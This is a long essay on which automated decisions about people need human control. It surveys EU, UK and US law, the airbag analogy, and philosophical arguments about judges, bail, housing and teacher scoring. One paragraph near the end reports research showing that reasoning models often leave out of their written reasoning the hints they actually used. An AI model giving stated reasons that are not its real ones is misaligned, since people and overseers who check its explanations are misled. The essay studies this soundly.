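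The main change is that a British company may now generally automate a decision that meets the threshold, provided it tells the person, lets her respond and contest the result, and offers human intervention. Tighter limits remain where the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. In the EU, the company must first find an exception that covers the decision. Both sets of rules identify the same decisions as grave, so lawmakers can evidently agree on which decisions are grave and still differ on how much human control those decisions require.

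The European Commission proposed a revision of Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi argued that this change to the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

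National governments seem to have resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to delegations on 20 February, and in March EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed a draft Council compromise that appeared to have dropped the changes. That draft was a negotiating position without legal force, so the article's original wording, as the CJEU interpreted it in SCHUFA, still applied while the negotiations continued.

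### The gap around criminal justice

A bail decision has higher stakes than almost any loan, but the GDPR does not apply when police, prosecutors or criminal courts process data to investigate crimes or punish offenders. A separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, applies instead. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. The directive makes no exception for a suspect's consent, because someone in police custody is in a poor position to refuse.

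If a European court used the Public Safety Assessment as New Jersey does, Article 11 would probably not prohibit it, because a judge signs every order. A lawyer might extend the reasoning in SCHUFA to argue that a score which judges nearly always follow is itself the decision. Article 11 is worded similarly to the GDPR provision at issue in SCHUFA, but that judgment concerned only the GDPR.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 goes further by banning AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban took effect in February 2025 and does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

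The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 11. The limits on risk scores in American courts come mostly from judgments such as the one in Loomis's case and from scattered state laws. Idaho, for example, has since 2019 barred developers and users of pretrial risk tools from citing trade secrecy to withhold information from a party to a criminal case.

### Laws that list the decisions that matter

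Under Article 22, somebody has to judge in each case whether an effect is significant. Newer laws often list the areas of life in which stakes are usually high, to spare companies that judgement.

Annex III of the AI Act is the longest such list. It classes AI systems as "high-risk" if their makers intend them for certain uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. The entry for essential services covers systems that evaluate eligibility for public benefits or assess people's creditworthiness. The annex does not name private tenancies, but the Act's preamble explains that credit scores are included partly because they determine access to housing. The entry for justice covers tools that help judges research facts and apply the law, and the preamble adds that a human must make the final decision.

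Companies that build high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. A system on the list can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but never if it profiles individuals. The Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a score that clerks could add up on paper from a points table might not count as AI, even though the stakes for the defendant would be the same.

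The duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Colorado's legislature passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, but it will never take effect because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before it was due to start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the change as a move from regulating "high-risk" AI systems to regulating the use of automated tools in "consequential decisions". The new statute omits the annual impact assessment and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, according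 to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a consequential decision mainly as one about a person's access to education, employment, residential property, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. It excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions," such as routine scheduling, unless they materially influence access to anything on the list. The statute applies when an automated tool that processes personal data materially influences a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Having a human sign off on the decision therefore does not exempt a landlord from the law, as it might under Article 22.

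If a landlord uses such a tool in rejecting an applicant, the applicant gets an explanation within 30 days, a way to correct false data, and a chance of "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to override the result, training for the task and access to the underlying evidence, and must not simply default to the software's output. If these rules had covered Mary Louis, the management company could not have merely told her that it accepted no appeals, and she could have asked for someone to read her references. But she could not have demanded that her score of 324 be corrected, because the statute exempts scores and predictions from the duty to correct.

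The landlord need only offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under rules that Colorado's Department of Law adopted on 19 November 2026, this depends on factors that include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The stakes therefore determine which decisions the Colorado law covers, and they also affect whether a particular person gets a reviewer, much as in the comparison of *r* × *L* with *c*.

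The list in the statute leaves out criminal justice. It includes essential government services, but the Department of Law stated in October that the statute does not apply to state and local governments, as Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports. A county that used a computer to rank homeless people would have no duties under it. The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court has temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing it after Elon Musk's company xAI sued.

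California's privacy regulator wrote similar rules, with the same starting date, for "significant decisions" about finance, housing, education, work and health care. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if an employee who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A landlord who reads an applicant's references alongside the score would probably fall outside California's rules but could still fall under Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) adds in *A view from DC* that California's rules apply only to businesses that the state's privacy act covers, so many small landlords may be exempt.

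California has gone furthest in restricting automated dismissals. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer who relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the statute does not define "primarily", so courts will probably have to.

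The argument over this law was largely about how much the decisions affect people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 947* (2026), contains a warning that relying on such systems for "life-impacting decisions" can be hazardous. Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025 that also covered decisions such as hiring and promotion. He objected that it required businesses to give notice when they used "even the most innocuous tools", the trade publication HR Dive reported. One defence of the narrower law is that a fired worker loses an income she has built her life around, while a rejected applicant can try other employers. That defence is weaker if those employers use the same hiring software.

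| Rule | Which decisions it covers | How much automation triggers it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Solely automated, including a score on which the decider draws strongly | In force |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Those in policing and criminal justice with adverse legal or significant effects | Solely automated | In force through national laws |
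| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | No meaningful human involvement | In force |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Uses on a list, including benefits, credit, policing and courts | Any AI system intended for the use, apart from minor supporting roles | High-risk duties begin 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Seven areas, including housing but not criminal justice | Output materially influences the decision | Begins 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold |
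| California privacy rules | Finance, housing, education, work and health care | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Begin 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Firing and discipline | Sole reliance is illegal; primary reliance requires corroboration | Begins 1 July 2027 |

Lists make the law more predictable, but they are only a rough guide to the stakes of any single decision. For the invented defendant in New Jersey, being a year older would have meant only slightly lighter monitoring, which hardly needs a special safeguard even though the decision arises in a criminal court. A serious decision can also fall outside a list because the drafters did not think of it or because a government deploys the system.

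### The airbag

A car's airbag controller makes a life-or-death decision. Sensors register a sudden loss of speed, the controller compares the signal with a stored threshold, and the bag inflates, all in about a twentieth of a second. The driver may die if the bag wrongly fails to inflate, but a bag that inflates when it shouldn't can also kill. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes.

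When a computer decides whether to inflate an airbag, the stakes are very high on all three components. The harm is severe and permanent, and a driver in the middle of a crash cannot go elsewhere. Yet nobody thinks that airbags threaten human agency, so high stakes alone cannot explain why a computer's decision would threaten it.

A defender might reply that human control is impossible here because no one has time to deliberate during a crash. This explains why people accept the airbag, but it fits poorly with the claim that high stakes by themselves endanger agency. If they did, drivers would regret losing control to the airbag even while accepting it in order to survive, and they do not seem to. Engineers also exercise control beforehand, by choosing the threshold and testing it. New Jersey officials do something similar when they write the grid for pretrial release, so the defender would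 have to explain why control in advance is enough for a crash but not for a bail hearing.

A more promising reply is that the airbag serves the person whose life is at stake. A driver wants to survive and would choose the same threshold herself if she had the engineers' knowledge, whereas a court detains a defendant for other people's benefit. The history of airbags gives this reply some support. From 1998, after it became clear that airbags endangered some small adults and children, US regulators allowed owners at particular risk to have an on-off switch fitted. This let owners choose beforehand whether to rely on the airbag, but nobody proposed that a human control it during the crash.

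But the defender is now considering whose purposes the decision serves, as well as the stakes. This does not separate all the cases neatly either. Allegheny County ranks homeless people in order to help them, so anyone who still wants human control over that ranking must have another reason, perhaps that giving a place to one person means refusing it to another.

Lawyers can answer that the statutes never relied on stakes alone. Article 22 protects people against automated processing of their personal data, and Colorado's law covers only decisions about an individual by tools that process such data. Street lamps and basic airbags don't meet this requirement because they don't process personal data. Modern airbags are a less clear case. In many cars the controller uses a higher deployment threshold if the occupant is wearing a seat belt, and a sensor in the passenger seat can switch the airbag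 off when it detects a child's weight. These inputs describe a person and can determine whether she lives, but the controller does not estimate how she is likely to behave or decide what she may have. The most defensible version of the stakes view therefore seems to be that a decision needs human control if it is grave and also judges a particular person or allocates something to them, a second condition that excludes the airbag.

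The AI Act shows the same division. Annex III includes AI systems that serve as safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and the preamble gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example. If such a system fails, thousands of people may be in danger, which is a good reason for strict testing, but the system doesn't decide anything about any particular person. A sophisticated lighting controller at a dangerous junction might qualify as high-risk, while a simple timer would not, but neither would make decisions about a resident's life.

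The Act aims to protect health and safety as well as fundamental rights, so it is reasonable that its "high-risk" category is not simply a list of threats to agency. The drafters themselves distinguished the two in Article 86, which entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. The article expressly excludes systems for critical infrastructure.

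The argument from the cost of mistakes supports checking grave decisions carefully, but not necessarily having a person check them. *r* measures only how many errors a check corrects, and a second program might correct more of them than a tired official. If a county could show that, the argument would support using the program. Defenders who still want a person to decide must argue that a person offers something besides accuracy, such as the ability to listen to an excuse that a form's designers did not anticipate.

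### Small decisions

Software may also limit a person's agency without making any single high-stakes decision. Moving a shop assistant's shift by half an hour has little effect on her, but if the software moves her shifts every week for a year, she may be unable to arrange childcare or take an evening class, even though no single change was serious enough to trigger a right to review. Colorado's legislators gave routine scheduling as an example of a low-stakes decision.

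Defenders can reply that regulators should assess the whole series of changes as one decision, because the employer made a single choice to install the software and that choice governed every later shift. This is a reasonable extension of the view, and it resembles how the CJEU looked past the formal refusal to the score that determined it. It works best where one deployer controls the whole series, and is harder to apply when the changes come from an employer, a landlord, a bank and a benefits office, each with its own system and only a small effect.

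## The line drawn by the need for human judgement

Some writers think a judge should set bail even if a program would make fewer mistakes, because certain decisions call for a kind of judgement or responsibility that machines lack. The argument from stakes would favour the program in that case. These writers could say that if a computer had set the same bail for Keith White, he would have spent just as long in jail and would also have lost the chance to be judged by a person. Switching on a street lamp doesn't take this kind of judgement, so residents don't lose anything similar when a sensor does it.

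### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the best-known early version of this view. In 1966 he had created ELIZA, a simple chatbot, and he was troubled that users believed it was intelligent. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, deciding is a computational activity that people can ultimately program, while choosing is the product of judgement, which can take account of emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

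A bail hearing involves both deciding and choosing, in Weizenbaum's sense. Adding up a defendant's points on the PSA is deciding. A judge who hears that the defendant missed court because he was in hospital has to choose whether to trust him. An engineer chose the street lamps' threshold of 35 lux, and the controller only decides whether the reading has fallen below it.

Weizenbaum's claim was moral and did not depend on what computers could do. He accepted that they can make judicial decisions and may even reach correct ones, as the long quotations from his book in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) show. He objected that they would do so on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that people ought not to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knows how to make computers wise.

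The conclusion is less absolute than it sounds, because Weizenbaum wrote that people do not *now* have a way of making computers wise. If engineers found one, this argument would no longer hold. He also gave no test for which tasks demand wisdom. Sentencing presumably does and lighting a street doesn't, but his argument doesn't settle whether managing a housing waiting list does. Later writers have tried to fill both gaps, mostly by looking for something human decision-makers offer that no improvement in machines could replace.

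### Judges who could stand in the dock

One proposal is that a judge should be someone who could be in the defendant's place. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call this property *role-reversibility*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, whoever judges other people should be liable to go through the same process and suffer the same effects.
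2. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison.
3. A machine therefore should not judge people, at least in settings such as criminal trials, even if its verdicts would be better.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors come from the same public as the defendant and return to it afterwards, so each can think that she might have been on trial herself. They argue that this makes judgement a form of self-rule, and add, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They admit that juries did not arise to provide self-rule, but think it is among the best reasons to keep them.

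In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. The last claim is hard to accept without qualification. Sentencing guidelines can tell judges to be more lenient with offenders who repent, and a program could apply such a rule. But a program might be unable to recognise a reason for leniency that nobody had thought to write down.

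A more practical difficulty is that a judge may never be a defendant. The law applies to her as it does to White, but a judge with a secure salary is unlikely ever to be jailed because she cannot afford bail. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can say that being subject to the law is enough, however small her chance of being in White's position. But the sympathy that is supposed to lead to mercy probably depends on how easily the judge can imagine being in that position. The idea fits housing even less well, since the staff who turned down Mary Louis may never need a voucher, and few people think this alone disqualifies them from assessing tenants.

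*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) questions the first premise, arguing that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which a legal system with AI judges might achieve without it. For example, its purpose might be to stop judges from imposing burdens they would not accept themselves. A program has no interests that would tempt it to do this, and the legislators who approve its rules would be subject to them. Role-reversibility could then be necessary for human judges but not for machines. The dispute depends on whether citizens are owed judgment by an equal for its own sake, in which case nothing could substitute for it.

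### Someone to answer for the decision

The philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) gives an argument that does not require the judge to be a possible defendant. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, he asks whether AI could replace judges, leaving aside tools that only advise them. He tests the proposal on consistency in applying the law, where machines look strongest. He uses a narrow sense of the rule of law, as a set of formal requirements, such as that laws should be public, clear and stable, and that officials' decisions should match them.

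Human judges are often inconsistent. Tasioulas cites a study of the US asylum system that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his co-authors use as an example. Officials there allocated applications to judges at random, yet one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. A program would give the same answer in identical cases as long as its code stayed the same. Eugene Volokh, another legal scholar, thinks that only the result matters, not the process, so he would accept an AI judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges.

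Tasioulas replies that the process matters too. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The rule of law is valuable mainly because it respects people's *rational autonomy*, their capacity to weigh reasons and act on them.
2. To respect this capacity fully, an official must reach a decision because the law supports it, justify it to the person concerned and answer for it.
3. AI systems of the kind now known cannot commit themselves to the law or to a ruling, so they cannot answer for one.
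4. Replacing a judge with such a system therefore loses something valuable, even if every ruling matches the law.

A human judge commits to following the law at all, to making decisions that match it, and to this ruling in this case. She could have refused any of these commitments, so the losing side can hold her to account for what she did. Tasioulas thinks litigants can value this even when they strongly disagree with the outcome, and that it partly explains why people with a weak case still want their day in court.

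Tasioulas accepts that humans are also responsible for automated decisions, because someone designed the system and someone adopted it, but thinks this differs from the responsibility of a person who decides a particular case. The officials who wrote New Jersey's grid can explain why a given pair of scores leads to a given level of monitoring, and they owe that explanation to everyone the grid affects. But none of them considered the 22-year-old accused of theft, whereas the judge who signs his order has made a decision about him and can be asked to explain it.

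Tasioulas finds some support in a remark by the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even if the human might make more errors. Dhami herself prefers algorithmic sentencing. Her remark shows that some offenders have this preference, but it is an impression from her work. It doesn't show how common the preference is, or that an offender would keep it if the human's errors were likely to add a year to his sentence.

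Tasioulas says these considerations do not by themselves settle whether courts may use AI judges, and he leaves open how far greater accuracy could outweigh them. Courts have mostly taken a firmer position. Stern (2024), a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, reports in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* that courts in most jurisdictions want AI to widen access to justice and reduce administrative work, but strongly believe that, at least for now, it should not replace judicial decisions.

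The argument applies more easily to courts than to private housing. A judge acts in the community's name and applies a law the defendant was expected to follow. A landlord chooses a tenant largely for her own reasons and usually doesn't have to justify a refusal beyond giving the notices the law requires. A public housing agency is closer to a court, since it distributes housing assistance on the public's behalf under published criteria.

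### Feeling and moral judgement

Solove and Matsumi are sceptical of software that advises as well as software that decides. They reject two common arguments for using such software. The first, which they call the "Awful Human Argument", is that people decide so badly that machines can do better. The second, the "Better Together Argument", is that machines can improve human decisions even where they should not replace them.

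Their own argument is that software favours facts that come as numbers and currently cannot take into account the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. They add that having a person review a program's output does not reliably make up for this, because people often review it badly. They conclude that institutions should be much slower to delegate decisions about people, even in part. This conclusion applies to the PSA and COMPAS, whereas Tasioulas's argument has little bearing on them as long as a judge really decides.

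The premise about numbers has become weaker since Solove and Matsumi wrote. A language model can read references like Mary Louis's or an applicant's explanation of an old debt, so software no longer has to ignore evidence in words. They can still rely on the premise about emotion and morality, but feelings also mislead. Sunstein and his co-authors give the example of a judge whose decisions vary with whether his football team lost at the weekend. The argument for emotion must therefore be that it more often helps judges notice what matters than distracts them, which is partly an empirical claim.

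### The non-delegable core

A recent proposal tries to keep Weizenbaum's limit without basing it on what machines lack. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments must not delegate certain decisions to algorithms, however capable the algorithms become. This *non-delegable core* consists of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. The paper's examples include bail, welfare and child protection decisions.

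Weizenbaum thought computers lacked compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues leave open whether algorithms can make decisions as good as those of humans. They argue that human judgement is needed because legitimate authority must ultimately rest with a human being who bears responsibility and whom others can punish, remove or overrule. They think this person must be present in the act of deciding, and that supervising from a distance or reading the results afterwards is not enough.

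The pressure to delegate will probably increase as systems improve. The better a system performs, the harder it becomes for an official to justify overruling it, and an official who always defers has in effect handed the decision to the system. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, which sent automated debt notices to people who had received benefits, the government gradually removed human review. Hundreds of thousands of the debts were later found unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

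Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that it is enough for humans to have written the rules a system follows. They reply that decisions in the core are precisely those that no prior rule can settle. The second is that another AI system could check the first. They reply that this only lengthens the chain without bringing it to a responsible person. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that a good algorithm can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They concede this, but say that it improves what the system does without supplying anyone to answer for it.

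Engin and colleagues' reply about prior rules is convincing for the part of the core where decisions need moral judgement that nobody can specify in advance. It is less convincing for a fine for driving at 45 in a 30 zone, which is coercive but which a rule can settle almost completely. They also describe how ministers traditionally answered for every decision made under their authority, including thousands they never saw. If a minister can be accountable for a clerk's decision without being present, she could perhaps be accountable for a program's. Engin and colleagues need a further reason why presence matters where the rule leaves nothing to judge.

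The criterion of irreversible consequences seems to cover an automatic brake on a public railway, which is the same problem the airbag raised for the stakes view. One possible reply is that braking a train is not an exercise of governing authority. But that reply makes it less clear whether the core includes a private landlord's refusal, which may do lasting harm without being an act of government. An ordinary street-lighting schedule falls more clearly outside the core, because according to the paper the core does not apply where no fundamental right, coercive power or irreversible consequence is at stake.

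### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards, which is a more precise way to identify decisions that need judgement. A *rule*, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, fixes in advance which facts lead to which result. A *standard*, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, states an aim and leaves someone to apply it to the facts. Rules make decisions predictable and consistent, while standards let decision-makers respond to circumstances the drafters did not foresee.

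In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that agencies should automate decisions governed by rules and leave those governed by standards to people, partly because programmers can otherwise end up making policy. Suppose a benefits law excuses claimants who miss an appointment for "good cause". A programmer turning this into code might accept only a hospital admission. A claimant who missed her appointment because her child was ill would then lose her benefit under a rule that no legislator voted for and that the programmer may not realise he has made.

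Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, explains why frontline officials such as judges and social workers cannot simply choose between the two. The public expects them to treat everyone alike and also to respond to each person's situation, and more of one usually means less of the other. Green combines the need for discretion with a question about the software, namely whether it is trustworthy. The two questions produce a grid, which in simplified form looks like this:

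| | The algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision needs little discretion** | The program may decide | People apply the rule without the program |
| **The decision needs much discretion** | A person decides, with the program as advice only if evidence shows that it helps | A person decides without the program |

Street lighting belongs in the top left cell because the controller follows a rule and engineers can check with a light meter whether it works. If dirt on the sensor keeps a lamp on all day, the lighting moves to the top right cell until somebody cleans the sensor, but it still doesn't require human judgement.

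Bail belongs in the bottom row, because a judge has to decide whether a particular person will come back to court and what conditions would be reasonable. But this does not make the PSA acceptable as advice. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and doubts that people can do what the policies ask of them. Before a court used the tool, Green would require it to show that judges make better decisions with the tool than without it.

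Much of the work of managing a housing waiting list follows rules, since many public housing agencies order applicants by date or lottery and give fixed preferences to groups such as veterans. A program can sort such a list at least as well as a clerk, and an applicant gains little if the clerk does it by hand. Other parts of the work need judgement. When a US public housing agency finds something unfavourable in an applicant's past, federal rules require it to consider when the conduct happened and how serious it was. In Green's scheme, a person should decide whether an eviction eight years ago still matters, and the program can then put the applicant in the right place on the list.

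Allegheny County's ranking of homeless people is harder to classify. Once the model exists, calculating a score from county records takes no discretion. But officials made a moral decision in advance for everyone when they chose to rank people by their risk of serious harm rather than by how long they had waited. People who think each case needs fresh judgement will put the ranking in the bottom row, while those who think fairness requires the same criterion for all will put it in the top row.

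Lawmakers can also move a decision from one row of the grid to the other. Some American courts use bail schedules that assign a sum of money to each charge, and a program could apply a schedule without discretion. The grid would then permit automation, although the defendant's situation would be no simpler than before. The grid shows who should decide once the law has set the amount of discretion, but people who want human judgement must also explain why the law should leave room for it.

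### When discretion is arbitrary

The asylum figures are the most serious evidence against leaving room for human judgement. An applicant refused by the judge who admitted 5% had a human being to hear her and answer for the decision. But she would almost certainly have preferred the judge who admitted 88%, and she was assigned to one or the other by chance. Green notes that discretion makes people depend on the morality of individual unelected officials, and Huq, a legal scholar, doubts that human decision-makers treat people more individually than machines do.

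Tasioulas replies that departing from a rule is not arbitrary if there are good reasons to depart and judges reliably recognise them. This is a fair point about discretion in principle, but the asylum judges received cases at random, so differences between applicants cannot plausibly explain most of the 83-point gap between the two judges. At least one of them often failed to recognise good reasons.

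Such a gap does not show that a program should decide instead, because a legislature could reduce it by narrowing the range of permitted outcomes or requiring judges to justify unusual decisions in writing. But both measures restrict the judgement that defenders of this view want to protect. They have to say how much inconsistency is worth accepting to keep an answerable judge, and none of these writers gives a figure or a method for finding one.

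### Whether a language model can give reasons

People used to complain that algorithms made decisions without explaining them, but a language model can now write a page of fluent reasons for almost any decision. Suppose it drafts an order for the young man accused of theft, citing his pending charge and the hearing he missed six months ago. He can read the order and show it to his lawyer, but the reasons it gives may not be the actual reasons for his treatment.

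Tasioulas would ask whether the explanation exists, whether the defendant can understand it, whether it justifies the decision and whether it caused the decision. Fluent text helps most with understanding. An explanation may still fail to justify, and his example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. It was often right, but snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf. He calls even a proper legal justification "fool's gold" if something else produced the decision and the justification was written afterwards, sometimes by a separate system.

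Volokh avoids this problem by requiring only that an AI judge give reasons that support its decision, whether or not they led to it. A 2025 experiment gives his position some unexpected support. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected the model and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy influenced the judges. Since changing the law changed the model's answer, the law seems to have helped cause the decision, which is what Tasioulas asks for. This result will also worry anyone who values mercy, and Posner and Saran could not prompt the model into behaving more like the judges.

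Other research from 2025 points the opposite way. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions and checked how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. A defendant given reasons like these could use an appeal to challenge grounds that had not determined the outcome. Both models are now old, and the questions were not legal cases, so the figures do not show how often a current system's legal reasons would mislead.

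The reasons people give for a decision may also not be its real causes, and nobody could rerun Loomis's sentencing without COMPAS to check his judge's account. An auditor can rerun a program with the missed hearing deleted from the file and see whether the recommendation changes. If the reasons given must be the real causes, machines may eventually be easier to check than judges.

Engin and colleagues argue that simulating the output of judgement differs from exercising judgement, however good the output, because legitimacy depends on who bears responsibility for the decision. On their account, a model's draft could help a judge, but even with better checking the model could not replace her. Someone who agrees with Volokh will think this makes the judge's role a formality, since the defendant would have the same text and the same right to appeal whether the judge or the model decided.

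Part of the disagreement arises because reasons serve two purposes. They give people something to check and dispute, and a model can write reasons that do this if they match the real basis of the decision. They also express somebody's commitment to the decision, which requires a person to adopt them. Judges already do this when they sign opinions drafted by their clerks. A judge who reads a model's draft, tests it against the file and is prepared to defend it has arguably made its reasons her own. If she signs it unread, the defendant or claimant receives a signed decision that no one can explain. Critics feared that referees might do this when Nevada planned to have a Google model draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals.

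## The line drawn by what affected people could reasonably accept

A claimant who receives a ruling that nobody can explain has grounds for complaint, whether a judge or a program produced it. Some philosophers think certain computer decisions are wrong more because of complaints like this than because no human was involved. They would judge a bail or housing system by whether the people it governs, including those who lose out, have good enough reason to accept it.

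Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call their version of this idea the *Reasonable Endorsement Test* in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, a part of their book *Algorithms and Autonomy*. Under this test, an action is permissible only if it is allowed by principles that everyone subject to the action could reasonably endorse. A court may therefore use a program to score defendants only if every defendant, including those who end up in jail, could reasonably endorse the principles behind the practice.

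The test depends on what people could reasonably accept, not on whether they actually agreed. A defendant might have good reason to accept the PSA without ever having consented to it. Signing a landlord's screening form shows that an applicant agreed to be screened, but the applicant might still have no good reason to accept the screening.

### Kant, Rawls and Scanlon

Rubel and colleagues build the test from several older theories, including Immanuel Kant's. Kant held that people can decide for themselves what matters in life, and that others must respect this capacity and never treat them merely as a means to someone else's ends. A school may benefit from a teacher's work, for instance, but it must also treat her as someone with aims of her own.

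The political philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it. Someone who might turn out to be either a defendant or a victim of crime would want bail rules that both could accept. Rawls also assumed that people are reasonable, meaning they will accept fair terms of cooperation as long as others do.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon applied a similar idea to how individuals treat each other. He thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To reject a principle reasonably, a person must compare her own burden with those of other people. A man awaiting trial for a series of armed robberies would rather go home, but his objection to detention may be weaker than his likely victims' objection to his release.

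According to Rubel and colleagues, a person can endorse a principle either because it fits her own values or because it is a fair term of cooperation, even if she loses something by it. The Reasonable Endorsement Test also requires that an arrangement be justified to each person separately. Under the argument based on the harm mistakes cause, a benefit to many people can outweigh a severe loss to a few, because gains and losses are added together regardless of who bears them. Under the test, those few must also have sufficient reason to accept the arrangement.

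### How Washington scored its teachers

Rubel and colleagues' main example is IMPACT, a system that the public schools of Washington, DC, used to find and remove ineffective teachers. In 2010 the district fired teachers with scores in roughly the bottom 2%, and in 2011 roughly the bottom 5%.

A large part of the score came from a *value-added model*, which estimates how much a teacher contributed to her students' results on annual tests. In a simplified version, the model might use the results of similar students to predict that her class would average 60. If the class averaged 64, she would get credit for the extra four points.

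Rubel and colleagues accept that there was a plausible case for IMPACT. It gave head teachers less room to reward their favourites, and better teaching could have justified some harm to teachers. But they argue that IMPACT was wrong because teachers could not reasonably endorse it, and they give four conditions that affect whether people can endorse a system.

*Reliability* means consistent accuracy, though not perfection. The American Statistical Association reported that teachers account for about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores, and that value-added scores have standard errors large enough to make rankings unstable. In the city's poorest ward, 88% of students came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in the wealthiest. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the model could not reliably distinguish bad teaching from the effects of poverty. The 1% to 14% figure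 shows how small the teacher's share of the variation is, but it does not prove their conclusion by itself, because the model is meant to separate that share from everything else.

Alyson Perschke, a fourth-grade teacher, did so well in classroom observations that evaluators asked to film her as an example to others. That same year, her value-added score pulled her overall rating down to average. Her experience shows why a good teacher might hesitate to let her job depend on such a score, though one case can't establish how often the model was wrong.

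*Responsibility* means that the system should judge people on things they can fairly be held responsible for. Rubel and colleagues imagine two teachers whose students really did learn little. One did not assign suitable work, while the other taught in a room without working air conditioning. Only the first teacher is responsible for her low score. The second could perhaps have repaired the air conditioner herself, but it would be unreasonable to expect that of her.

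They call the *stakes* perhaps the most important condition. A teacher might have accepted her score despite its flaws if the district had sent it to her privately, as information about her teaching. She had much more reason to object once the score could end her career.

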